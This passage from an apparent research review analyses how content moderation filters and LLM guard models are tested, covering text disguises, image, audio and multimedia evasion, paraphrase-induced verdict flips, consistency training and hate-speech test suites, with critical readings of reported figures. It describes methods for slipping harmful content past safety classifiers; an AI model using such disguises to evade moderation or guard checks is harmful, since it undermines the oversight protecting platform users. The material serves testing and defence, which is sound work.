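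They tested it on 520 harmful requests, disguised in six ways. The model makes five yes-or-no decisions about each request, one for each category of harm. Without normalisation, the disguises changed an average of 8.7% of these decisions. Normalisation reduced this to 3.0%. It lowered the rate for look-alike letters from 5.5% to zero, but the rate for a heavy mixture of disguises only fell from 12.4% to 7.8%. These rates aren't comparable with MTTM's, because they include all five decisions about every request, whether or not the model had flagged the original.

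Górski and colleagues call their measurement a "partly closed loop" because their normaliser reverses disguises that they applied themselves. The result doesn't show how well the model would perform against someone who knows about the normaliser and tries something else.

A simple cleaning step also can't recognise some of MTTM's disguises, because they are ordinary words, such as "hola" and "knight". Many Chinese look-alikes are ordinary characters too. For example, 兆 (omen) resembles 北 (north), but a program can't replace one with the other everywhere without spoiling normal text. This may be why Baidu's filter still missed 28.0% of the abusive posts with look-alike characters.

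*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalising incoming text was an effective defence, but that normalising the training data removed disguised examples the model could have learned from. Its final version therefore learns from raw text and normalises only the text it classifies. A moderation team would have to check whether the same holds for harmful posts. Testers should run the complete service, because testing the classifier alone would produce failures that normalisation prevents.

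### Counting the texts that the filter missed from the start

The error finding rate leaves out every harmful text that a system missed before anyone disguised it. That is reasonable for a robustness test, but it makes the rate a bad estimate of how much harmful text gets through.

The pornography test of Google's Perspective started with 537 messages. Perspective flagged 168 of them, so Wang and colleagues disguised only those. With look-alike characters, 62 of the 168 passed, an error finding rate of 36.9%. The other 369 messages had already passed without a disguise. If they would also pass when disguised, 431 of the 537 messages would get through, or about 80%.

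In general, if a system flags a share k of the original texts and has an error finding rate e, then:

share of the full set that passes = 1 − k × (1 − e)

Here k is 168/537, or 0.313, and e is 0.369. The formula assumes that disguising a missed text never makes the system flag it. That may occasionally be wrong, for instance if a filter treats odd symbols as a sign of spam. The next table gives the formula's results for several tests with look-alike characters.

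| Test | Original texts | Flagged without disguise | Error finding rate | Share of the full set that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | 1,633 | 1,306 | 19.4% | 36% |
| Google, pornography | 537 | 168 | 36.9% | 80% |
| Baidu, abuse | 1,515 | 985 | 28.0% | 53% |
| Baidu, advertisements | 1,000 | 280 | 51.0% | 86% |
| Huawei, abuse | 1,515 | 598 | 75.9% | 90% |

Even an error finding rate of 0.0% can be misleading. Baidu's detection of malicious advertisements had that rate on text with spaces inside words, but it had flagged only 280 of the 1,000 original advertisements, so by the same calculation 72% of the disguised ones would pass.

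The missing texts also affect comparisons between kinds of content. Without any disguise, Perspective missed 69% of the pornographic messages and 20% of the abusive ones. Among the messages it flagged undisguised, most disguises were less likely to get a pornographic message through than an abusive one. Wang and colleagues conclude from these lower error finding rates that Perspective is much better at detecting pornography than abuse, but the rates leave out the messages it missed.

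Some of the 369 messages that passed at first may not have been errors, because the collection of sexual text messages probably contains some that no site would block on their own. A tester can check by having people label a sample of the messages that passed. Reporting the number of original texts, the number flagged and the error finding rate together requires no extra labelling, and it lets readers work out both kinds of failure.

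### Retraining on the failed cases

Wang and colleagues also used the failures MTTM found to improve a model of their own. They trained a BERT classifier on 60% of the 24,802 tweets in one of their collections. They then gathered 300 disguised texts that fooled it, labelled them toxic, added them to the training data and retrained the model. The 300 texts were only about 2% of the size of the original training set.

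| Disguise | Error finding rate before | Error finding rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Masked characters | 43.9% | 2.5% |
| Switch to another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Similar-sounding words | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Abbreviations | 76.2% | 2.2% |
| Harmless sentences added | 12.0% | 0.0% |

The model improved greatly on disguised text with little extra training data, and its accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. But the same eleven relations produced both the training examples and the test cases, so the results don't show how the model would handle a new kind of disguise.

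They may not even show that the retrained model had learned to read look-alike characters in general. The program disguises only 20 target words and always chooses the most similar character it can find, so if it turns "hello" into "hel1o" once, it will do so every time. The retrained model could have memorised a short list of disguised words and still fail on "he11o". Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the 300 training examples came from messages they reused in the test.

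The model might also have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse, since all 300 added texts were toxic. The accuracy figure might not reveal this shortcut, because a test set of ordinary tweets may contain few harmless messages that are deliberately disguised. A fairer test would leave some relations and target words out of the training examples and test the model on those, and it would include disguised harmless messages in both the training and test sets.

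*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) provides data that would help with this. Its Korean dataset, KOTOX, contains disguised versions of both neutral and toxic sentences, so developers can show a model harmless text in disguise as well. Training on KOTOX improved the detection of disguised toxic text without making the model worse on plain text. (Developers can also train a model to answer alike on both versions of a text, a method covered in the next section.)

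### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Wang and colleagues argue that MTTM finds more errors in less time than adversarial attacks do. They attacked their own BERT classifier with PSO, which searches through combinations of replacement words, and BAE, one of the masked-model tools described earlier. PSO succeeded on 65.0% of the texts and BAE on 47.8%. Wang and colleagues compare these figures with rates above 85% for most of MTTM's relations.

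The rates above 85% seem to belong to a different model, since they match the results for HateXplain rather than those for the BERT classifier that PSO and BAE attacked. On the BERT classifier, before retraining, single relations had rates between 12.0% and 76.2%, averaging about 56%. Only four of the eleven rates were higher than PSO's, though eight were higher than BAE's. A combination of character-level and word-level disguises reached 81.4%, so MTTM could still outperform both attacks, but by much less than the paper implies.

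MTTM's speed advantage is more convincing. PSO took about 605 times as long as MTTM, and BAE about 73 times as long, because both repeatedly query the model while searching for a successful alteration. MTTM needs only one query per test case. A tester who pays for every query to a commercial service may prefer MTTM for that reason alone, even where an attack would find more errors.

### Pictures, video and speech

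People can also get harmful text past a filter by putting it in a picture. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) present OASIS, which turns toxic text into a picture and then disguises it. They collected 5,000 images from four social media sites, found 240 that were toxic and deliberately disguised, and derived 21 relations from them. Scribbling over the text was the most common disguise, at 46.3%.

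The March 2023 tests covered services from five companies. Results varied widely, even for a single disguise. When OASIS rotated pictures of abusive text, Google's service missed none and Baidu's missed all of them. The source input is text and the follow-up input is a picture, so a service might fail because it reads pictures badly rather than because of the disguise. Testing an undisguised picture of the same text would separate the two causes. Readability is also a problem, because people can't easily read a mirrored picture without flipping it back.

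A harmful message can also be split between media so that neither part is harmful alone. As a harmless example, a photograph of a cat can replace the first word of "Cats are lazy". *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents DUO, which makes such combinations from pictures, text and speech. Its metamorphic relation requires the label to stay the same when part of a toxic sentence moves to another medium. Baidu's service missed 99.78% of the malicious advertisements that DUO split between a picture and its caption, but its video service missed none when DUO made videos that showed a picture and text one after the other. A good result on one type of file doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even within one company.

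To show that the services work on ordinary content, the OASIS paper reports that they caught an average of 97.8% of 150 harmful images from the internet. The DUO paper gives the same figure and describes the images in the same way, but it tested Amazon's service instead of Microsoft's, so it is unclear which five services the figure applies to.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, extend the method to speech with MTAM. Most services appear to convert speech to text and then moderate the text, so a change in the sound can cause an error at the first stage even if a listener still understands every word. MTAM has 14 relations, such as changing the speed, adding an echo or substituting similar-sounding words. Average error finding rates for the five commercial services ranged from 16.7% for Nextdata to 51.1% for Tencent. (The abstract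 introduces these averages with "up to", but single relations reached 100%.)

Some of the audio tests were very small. The paper lists 33 source clips for Tencent's detection of malicious advertisements, but a reported rate of 7.7% is impossible with 33 clips. It matches one failure in 13, and nearly all the other rates in that test are also multiples of one thirteenth. If there were only 13 clips, each clip would change the failure rate by almost eight percentage points.

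MTAM's comparison with adversarial attacks is fairer than MTTM's, because Wang and colleagues ran all the methods on the same academic models. On the English model, MTAM had an error finding rate of 57.2%. PGD, an attack that uses the model's gradients, reached 90.5%, but it needs full access to the model, which testers of a commercial service rarely have. Two attacks that don't need access to the model's internals reached 35.0% and 10.5%, though the experiment limited them to ten rounds of searching, and such attacks usually need many more.

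## Testing guard models with paraphrases and training them to be consistent

MTTM disguises text the way people do when they try to get past a filter. But a moderation system can also change its verdict when a writer words the same message differently with no intent to deceive. Researchers have measured this mainly in guard models, the language models that judge whether a request or reply is safe.

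An older toxicity classifier such as Google's Perspective scores text for qualities fixed by its training data. A guard model typically reads the user's request as well as the reply. Many moderation systems built on language models also take a written policy in the prompt. *Case as Judge* (2026) explains that an operator can then revise the policy without collecting new training data, but that a small change in its wording may alter decisions about the same content. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the closure of Perspective as part of a wider shift to this kind of moderation.

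A reply's meaning can depend on the request. "That's a great point" is harmless after a remark about gardening but not after a call for violence. A tester therefore has to keep the request the same and reword only the reply.

Guard models often process different wordings of the same message, since a language model can decline a request in many ways. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, report that one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Scores below 0.5 mean unsafe, so the model wrongly flagged the second refusal. No attacker was involved, and a failure like this could happen in ordinary use.

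### Paraphrasing replies to six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos started with replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmful and harmless statements about social groups. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rephrased each reply several times, then judged which versions had kept the meaning. The researchers ran each set of remaining versions through six open guard models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

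Their main measure is the label flip rate, the percentage of original replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. They calculated it separately for originals that the guard model scored as confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 to 1).

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
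| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross the threshold. The unsafe band seems to contain very few replies, so its flip rates are weak evidence that rewording gets harmful replies past Llama Guard 8B half the time. Pinneri and Louizos report percentages without case counts, but 53.12% (the unrounded figure for ShieldGemma 2B) fits 17 out of 32, and 35.71% fits 5 out of 14. Multiples of those numbers would fit too, though a few dozen cases or fewer seems most likely. If 5 of 14 replies flipped, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 65%, which is too wide to tell which model is the most fragile. The safe band is much larger,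 since a rate of 0.06% is possible only with more than 1,500 replies.

The unsafe band may also contain harmless replies that the guard model flagged by mistake. When a paraphrase flips one of those to "safe", it corrects an error. Nobody labelled the replies, so the flip rate includes both these corrections and harmful replies that the model wrongly passed after paraphrasing.

Some flips may come from bad paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos report that their judge had over 90% precision on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, but it reached that level only with a confidence cut-off so strict that it recognised 6.5% of the true matches. At the similarity level they adopted, and without a strict cut-off, 64% of the pairs it accepted were true matches. Precision was probably better in the actual test, because most rewordings by a language model are sound, whereas only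 a quarter of the benchmark's pairs matched. If 80% of the rewordings were sound and the judge made errors at the same rates, 96% of those it accepted would be sound. It may have made more errors, though, because a subtly wrong paraphrase is harder to catch than a pair of unrelated sentences.

Two of their published examples, from a later test with unusual styles, show that paraphrasing can change a sentence's meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised Llama Guard 8B's score from 0.21 to 0.90, but the new version lets authorised people in. "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. This paraphrase turned a legal statement into a familiar taunt, so the difference in scores was justified.

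Better evidence comes from two sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked, one of refusals and one of agreements. Llama Guard 8B gave every refusal an average score of at least 0.95 across the prompts. Yet for at least one prompt, "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" scored 0.99 lower than the original refusal. That reply is harmless whatever the user asked, so the low score was an error, which the average of 0.976 does not show.

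### Why a label flip rate looks so high

A label flip rate counts sets of paraphrases, whereas MTTM's error finding rate counts individual test cases. If each paraphrase flips the label with probability q, independently of the others, then for n paraphrases:

label flip rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5%, this gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for ten paraphrases and 64% for twenty. A tester can raise the rate just by generating more paraphrases, even though the guard model is no worse.

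Flips are correlated across paraphrases of the same reply, since a reply near the threshold may flip under many rewordings. Suppose each set has ten paraphrases and 5% of all paraphrases flip the label. The label flip rate, meaning the share of sets with at least one flip, would be 5% if all ten always flipped together and 50% if no set contained more than one flip. A report should therefore include the number of paraphrases in each set and the flip rate per paraphrase alongside the label flip rate.

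*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) presents about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases, to find cases where a language model refuses one wording but accepts a near-identical one. The prompts had to score between 0.30 and 0.70 on a combined safety measure. Such borderline prompts are good for exposing these flips, but a flip rate measured on them would overstate how often flips occur in everyday requests.

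### Consistency training

MTTM's retraining added disguised texts labelled as toxic. Consistency training needs no labels. The developer runs a set of paraphrases through the guard model, chooses one target score for the whole set, and adjusts the model to bring every score closer to it. Pinneri and Louizos minimise the average distance from the target:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − target|

Here pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i. They train only a small number of added weights and leave the original model's weights unchanged.

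The result of consistency training depends on the target score. Suppose a guard model gives five paraphrases scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, where a score above 0.5 means safe. Three of the five are scored unsafe, but the mean is 0.55, so training towards the mean teaches the model to call all five safe. Training towards the median, 0.40, keeps the majority's label of unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos propose a target that depends on which way the scores are skewed. They convert each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and then use the quartiles to check whether a few scores are far above or below the rest. If a few are unusually high, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.30. If a few are unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is around the 40th percentile, which leans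 slightly towards "unsafe".

This method is conservative, as they call it, only for some sets of paraphrases. With scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, the target is 0.70, and training pulls the two low scores up towards "safe". If the reply is harmful and the model recognised this only with those two wordings, training removes the correct answers. Repairing translations by agreement has the same weakness.

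### A classifier that gives one answer to everything

A program that gives every text the same label, whether "safe" or "unsafe", passes every invariance test without distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones. Consistency training can push a model towards this behaviour if nothing else in the training rewards correct answers.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, saw this happen in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. When they trained it only to give paraphrased questions the same answer, it answered "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added a training term that rewarded correct answers, which requires labelled examples. On one set of chest X-rays, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy stayed about the same (84.2% before,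 82.3% after).

In the guard-model experiment, training towards the mean caused a milder form of the problem. It usually produced the fewest flips, but Pinneri and Louizos found that this was partly because it pushed scores towards "safe". For some models, no replies remained in the confidently unsafe band. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by about 1%. Training towards the median also lowered accuracy, while the skew-based target raised it by 2% to 3% on average.

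*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way a consistency penalty can do harm. Suppose a model's error is 0.1 on one version of a task and 0.5 on another. Training can close the gap by lowering the higher error or by raising the lower one. The paper proposes holding the error on the reliable version fixed and adjusting only the other. This requires the developer to know which version is reliable, which unlabelled paraphrases don't reveal.

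A report that a model's verdicts rarely change under paraphrase should also include its error rates on harmful and harmless text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both on about 1,400 labelled items. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. A model that flags nearly everything will probably change few verdicts when the text is reworded, so a paraphrase test alone could make it look robust.

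### Results after training

Training with the skew-based target reduced the average label flip rate for the six guard models from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points across the six models, with gains in five of them. ShieldGemma 2B had the largest relative drop in flips, at 81%, but its accuracy was 48% before training and 49% afterwards, which is lower than it would score by always choosing the more common of the two labels.

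The average flip rate is a poor summary because it gives the three confidence bands equal weight, even though one band has perhaps a few dozen replies and another has well over a thousand. Replies can also move between bands. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. Dividing by 5 moves a score of 0.20 to 0.43, from the unsafe band to the ambiguous one, but it can't move a score across 0.5. Temperature scaling reduced ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35.0% to 1.0% without changing any labels.

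Dividing the originals at 0.5 avoids this problem. The next table gives the label flip rates, in per cent, before and after consistency training.

| Guard model | Originals labelled unsafe | Originals labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.54 → 1.59 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.29 → 2.90 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.48 → 2.33 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.28 → 3.63 |
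| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.09 → 1.78 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.84 → 3.56 |

Flips from "unsafe" became rarer in every model, but flips from "safe" became more common in five of the six. Since most replies are rated "safe", the total number of flips may have gone up. For Llama Guard 8B, the 59.09% flip rate from "unsafe" is consistent with 13 flips among 22 replies. If another 2,000 replies were rated "safe", about 24 replies in total flipped before training and at least 32 afterwards. These counts are guesses from rounded percentages, but they show how the average can fall by 45% while more replies flip.

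A guard model's labels can flip more often under paraphrasing even as they become more accurate. Before training, Llama Guard 8B scored a statement that women avoid computer science because it is too hard at 0.94, and a slangy paraphrase at 0.90. The pair passed the invariance test, though both labels were arguably wrong. After training, the scores were 0.44 and 0.40. A guard model that flags more of these borderline statements will have more scores near the threshold, where rewording can easily change the label.

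Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that the models had not seen in training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. This table again uses the three confidence bands.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
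| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

They conclude that the improvement carries over to new styles. Most of the table supports this, but four of the 18 rates got worse, three of them in the confidently safe band. Even before training, the new styles caused far more flips in that band than ordinary paraphrases did, raising Granite Guardian 2B's rate from 0.77% to 49.4%. Some of these rewrites may have changed the meaning, since melodrama tends to make a statement stronger.

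### Language models as moderators in 2026

Tests of newer models have mixed results, partly because the tests reword different things. A language model used as a moderator may read a request, a reply and a policy, and it can give the same verdict when one of these is reworded but a different verdict when another is.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as a bank transfer. They reworded each user request in six ways in English and left the action unchanged. Because some models give varying outputs on repeated runs, they also ran a control that changed only the spaces in the request. The control alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

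Rewording the request had little further effect. Averaged over the six rewordings, it added at most 1.4 percentage points to the flip rate of any general-purpose model. ShieldAgent, a model built for this job, was the most sensitive, with an increase of 3.5 points. Translating the request had a larger effect. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili.

These rates count individual verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable to the much higher rates of Pinneri and Louizos. ShieldAgent's flip rates for the six rewordings ranged from 2.4% to 7.1% and added up to 30.6%, so the share of actions with at least one flip could be anywhere from 7.1% to 30.6%.

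Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed its verdict. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether, its verdicts still matched in all 3,660 comparisons. It caught 97.7% of the unsafe actions and blocked only 1.2% of the safe ones. But it apparently didn't use the request in this test, so its perfect consistency doesn't show that it can recognise equivalent requests.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reworded the policy instead. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope and exceptions. The most disruptive edit moved the exceptions to the front. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised the share of verdicts that changed by 9.1 percentage points over the rate for identical prompts. Rewrites caused no extra verdict changes in GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the study.

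Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, to make sure a model couldn't pass by ignoring the policy. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". They argue that the models respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but in their own figures the response to real changes is much larger. The cosmetic effect is still big enough to affect a close comparison between two systems.

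Other results suggest that some models give too little weight to the policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that 13 models mostly applied their own standards of safety, whatever definition the prompt gave them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave 95% and 96% of randomly chosen posts the same verdict however detailed the policy was. If most random posts are harmless, this agreement is weak evidence of reliability, since a model that never flagged anything would score 100%.

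A model's verdicts can agree often just by chance. If a model labels 99% of texts "safe" at random, two of its verdicts will agree 98% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by giving 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used it in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* to test six models that judged replies giving advice in areas such as finance, in English and five other languages. Command-A's safety verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less often, at 80.0%, but had an alpha of 0.58. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the replies, gave them all the same label, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues paraphrased the English replies, raw agreement on safety was again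 very high for all six models and alpha was much lower.

A model whose answers vary on some questions can still give the same wrong answer to every version of another question. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured how often this happened. When the versions were paraphrases, the rate was about 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5% for GPT-5.5.

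## Edits that should change the output, and harmless text wrongly flagged

A filter that ignores the word "not" will give "I will hurt you" and "I will not hurt you" the same label. Disguises and paraphrases can't reveal this fault because they don't change the meaning, so a system that ignores a decisive word can look very stable when tested with them. Even a filter that gives every text the same label passes every invariance test.

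Difference relations fill this gap. The tester makes an edit that should change the output and reports a violation if the output stays the same. In *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, Gupta, He and colleagues describe a case from the 2018 Winter Olympics. The Norwegian team's cooks used Google Translate to order 1,500 eggs in Korean, but the number became 15,000 in the translation. If a tester had changed 1,500 to 15,000 in the English sentence, both versions would probably have produced the same Korean order, and the tester could have spotted the error without reading Korean.

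### Different sentences with the same translation

Two sentences with different meanings should not have identical translations. Gupta and colleagues call this error pathological invariance, and their program looks for it in two ways.

The first way is to replace a word. The program hides one noun, verb, adjective, adverb or possessive pronoun at a time and uses BERT to generate alternatives. It then discards replacements that keep the meaning, which is the opposite of what the paraphrase filters do. It looks up synonyms in two online dictionaries and drops them, along with other forms of the same word, such as "said" for "say". It also parses both sentences and keeps the altered one only if a single word in the parse has changed, which removes many ungrammatical sentences. An optional last filter drops altered sentences whose embeddings are too similar to the original's.

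The second way is to remove a word or phrase. A parser finds noun, verb, prepositional and adverb phrases, and the program deletes them one at a time. It skips very short ones because they often add little meaning.

In both cases, the program translates the original and altered sentences and reports the pair only if the two translations are identical.

One source sentence said that what had started as a crisis at the southern border was "now a near system wide meltdown". BERT suggested replacing "meltdown" with "development". The two words are both nouns and aren't synonyms, so the altered sentence passed the filters. Google translated both sentences into the same Hindi, which said that the situation was "now a nearby system". It had mistranslated "near" and omitted "meltdown", so replacing that word made no difference. Structure-invariant testing would have measured a distance of 0 between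 the two translations and passed the pair.

Gupta and colleagues tested Google and Bing on translating the 200 CNN sentences from the structure-invariant experiment into Hindi and Chinese. Word replacement expanded the set to 31,766 sentences, and the required filters reduced it to 24,243. Without the optional filter, the program reported 799 pairs, and the researchers confirmed 452 of them (56.6%).

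| Translator and target language | Confirmed reports | All reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hindi | 84 | 131 | 64% |
| Google, Chinese | 182 | 303 | 60% |
| Bing, Hindi | 3 | 27 | 11% |
| Bing, Chinese | 183 | 338 | 54% |

Removing words or phrases led to far fewer reports, 92 in all, of which 54 were correct.

Fewer than 1% of the altered sentences had exactly the same translation as the original. The number for Bing's Hindi might be low because its translations were good, or only because its wording varied more from one sentence to the next. The test can't distinguish these explanations because any change in the translation counts as a pass, even if the translator still leaves out the meltdown and only moves a comma.

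The precision figures also depend on some debatable labels. The program changed "They left out that the pilots were not trained to handle it" to "They leaves out…", and Google translated both to mean that "they *said* that the pilots were not trained", which reverses the original meaning. Gupta and colleagues still counted the report as a false positive, because their rule excluded any pair with an ungrammatical altered sentence. In another pair, the program deleted "European" from "European Union", and the translator put it back. Gupta and colleagues counted this as an error, although a human translator might well have done the same.

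The optional similarity filter improves precision, but it removes many real failures. Without the filter, precision for Google's Chinese translations of the political sentences was 57.9%, with 92 correct reports. A threshold of 0.99 raised precision to 68.5% but left 61 correct reports, and 0.95 left only 13. Across the whole experiment, the strictest setting left 28 reports, all correct. Frias's audit showed that a one-word edit that reverses a sentence's meaning often scores very high on similarity, so the filter tends to discard some of the most useful tests.

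The method found 431 faulty Chinese translations, including 395 that structure-invariant testing and TransRepair both missed. This may be partly because it generated about eight times as many sentences as structure-invariant testing did.

Exact matching is less useful now. It found no errors in Xie and colleagues' tests of translators from 2023, though they tried only one altered version of each sentence. If a language model varies its wording from run to run, two full translations will rarely match, even when changing the word had no effect. A tester should instead use a word aligner to find the translation of the changed word and check whether it is different.

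### Small edits that reverse a verdict

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests for hate speech detectors that includes many edits of this kind. They first reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, and the other 11 contain harmless statements, each made from a hateful one with as few changes as possible, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants".

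Most of HateCheck's 3,728 test cases come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label. Since every case has a known label, HateCheck is strictly speaking a labelled benchmark, but each hateful statement and its harmless counterpart can also be used to test a difference relation, in which the edit should change the output.

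The next table shows the percentage of harmless cases that each of three of the four systems correctly allowed. The last row shows the percentage of hateful cases each correctly flagged.

| Kind of text | Example | BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No immigrant deserves to die." | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech with a quotation | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
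| Counter-speech without a quotation | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | 29.1 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Reclaimed slur | A proud or friendly use of a slur by a member of the group | 39.5 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two immigrants." | 20.6 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise | "Immigrants are great." | 21.7 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful cases | "I hate immigrants." | 75.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

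Perspective flagged 98.6% of statements such as "immigrants are scum", but it also flagged most of the sentences that quoted such statements to condemn them. SiftNinja, a commercial filter from the company Two Hat, appears to understand negation very well only because it allowed nearly everything, including 91% of the hateful cases.

Scoring pairs instead of single texts would have exposed both problems. A detector passes a pair only if it flags the hateful text and allows the harmless one, so its pass rate can't exceed its accuracy on either kind of text. On matched pairs, Perspective could pass at most 3.8% of the negation tests. SiftNinja could pass at most about 9% of all pairs, because it flagged so few of the hateful texts.

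These scores are dated, since Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja a month later. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. The kinds of contrast are still useful, though not all of them carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

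### Reclaimed slurs and missing context

Reclaimed slurs are particularly difficult because the right verdict may depend on who is speaking. The same sentence can be friendly between members of a group and abusive from an outsider. Editing the text can't distinguish these two cases, so the tester would have to change the information about the speaker, which many moderation systems don't receive.

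The audit in *Policy Over Purpose* deals with this by having members of the groups concerned label 300 posts, on the assumption that the author is also a member. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. The researchers tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3. Chance-corrected agreement with the human labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30.

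WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur. It was built to judge requests to a chatbot, so standalone posts may be an unfair test, but a site that used it to filter posts would have blocked all of these.

The audit also shows why a tester needs both halves of a pair. When the researchers told ShieldGemma in its policy that reclaimed language was allowed, the model mostly became more lenient. Its average score for a policy violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would probably miss more real abuse. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which could be mistaken for a better understanding of the posts.

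### Replacing the group that a text names

Changing "My neighbour is Muslim" to "My neighbour is Christian" changes the meaning, so a translator should produce a different sentence, but a moderation filter should allow both. Group substitution is therefore an invariance relation for moderation.

HateCheck's templates allow a simple version of this test because they repeat the same sentences with seven groups. The BERT model in the table above correctly classified 34.9% of the cases that named women and 69% to 74% of those that named each of the other groups. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group.

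Labels don't show a change in score that stays on one side of the threshold, so Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, compared scores instead. They audited services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, with more than five million queries in total. For the substitution test they chose 34 words for eight marginalised groups and paired each with a word for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" and "women" with "men". They then calculated:

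gap = score with the dominant group − score with the marginalised group

A negative gap means that naming the marginalised group makes the text look more hateful to the service. The auditors illustrate this with the sentence "Being … is fun", using the average score from all the services:

| Marginalised group | Score | Dominant group | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.06 |
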